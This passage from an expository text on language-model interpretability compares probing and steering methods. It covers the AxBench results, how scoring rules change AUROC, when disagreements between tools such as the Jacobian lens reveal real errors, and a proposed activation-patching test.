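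AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, scores methods separately on detecting concepts and steering toward them. According to Liu, mean-difference directions were the best detectors on Gemma 2, but prompting steered better than every method that changed activations. A method's rank on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on the other.

The mean difference ranked first at detection in AxBench, which seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that mean differences were much worse detectors than their best probes. One difference is that AxBench scores every token of a text and keeps the highest score, while Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. Keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC of Sadeghi and Becker's directions in all six cases, by up to 0.10, so the scoring rule matters. But they had fitted those directions to last tokens, so the test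 doesn't explain why the mean difference ranked first in AxBench.

### Which disagreements reveal an error

Results from two tools contradict each other only if they imply incompatible claims about the same activation and the same output. A probe can show that an activation contains information about truth even if steering along the probe's direction fails to make the model truthful. It would be a mistake to use the probe's AUROC to predict how well steering will work, to use a causal tracing map to choose where to edit, or to judge a function vector by its vocabulary projection.

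A tool makes a real error when it fails to do what it was designed to do. The Jacobian lens is meant to reveal concepts that the model could put into words. If Claude can report a line's length when asked, but the lens shows no number while Claude is using that length, the lens has missed a concept it should have revealed.

It remains unclear why steering did not correct the medical errors. Researchers could test this by matching up token positions in a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, then patching whole activations from the correct response into the incorrect one at several points before it goes wrong. If patching corrected the answer where steering had not, the problem would be the fixed direction, as in Xun's model. If early patches worked and late ones failed, the probe would be detecting the signal too late for correction.
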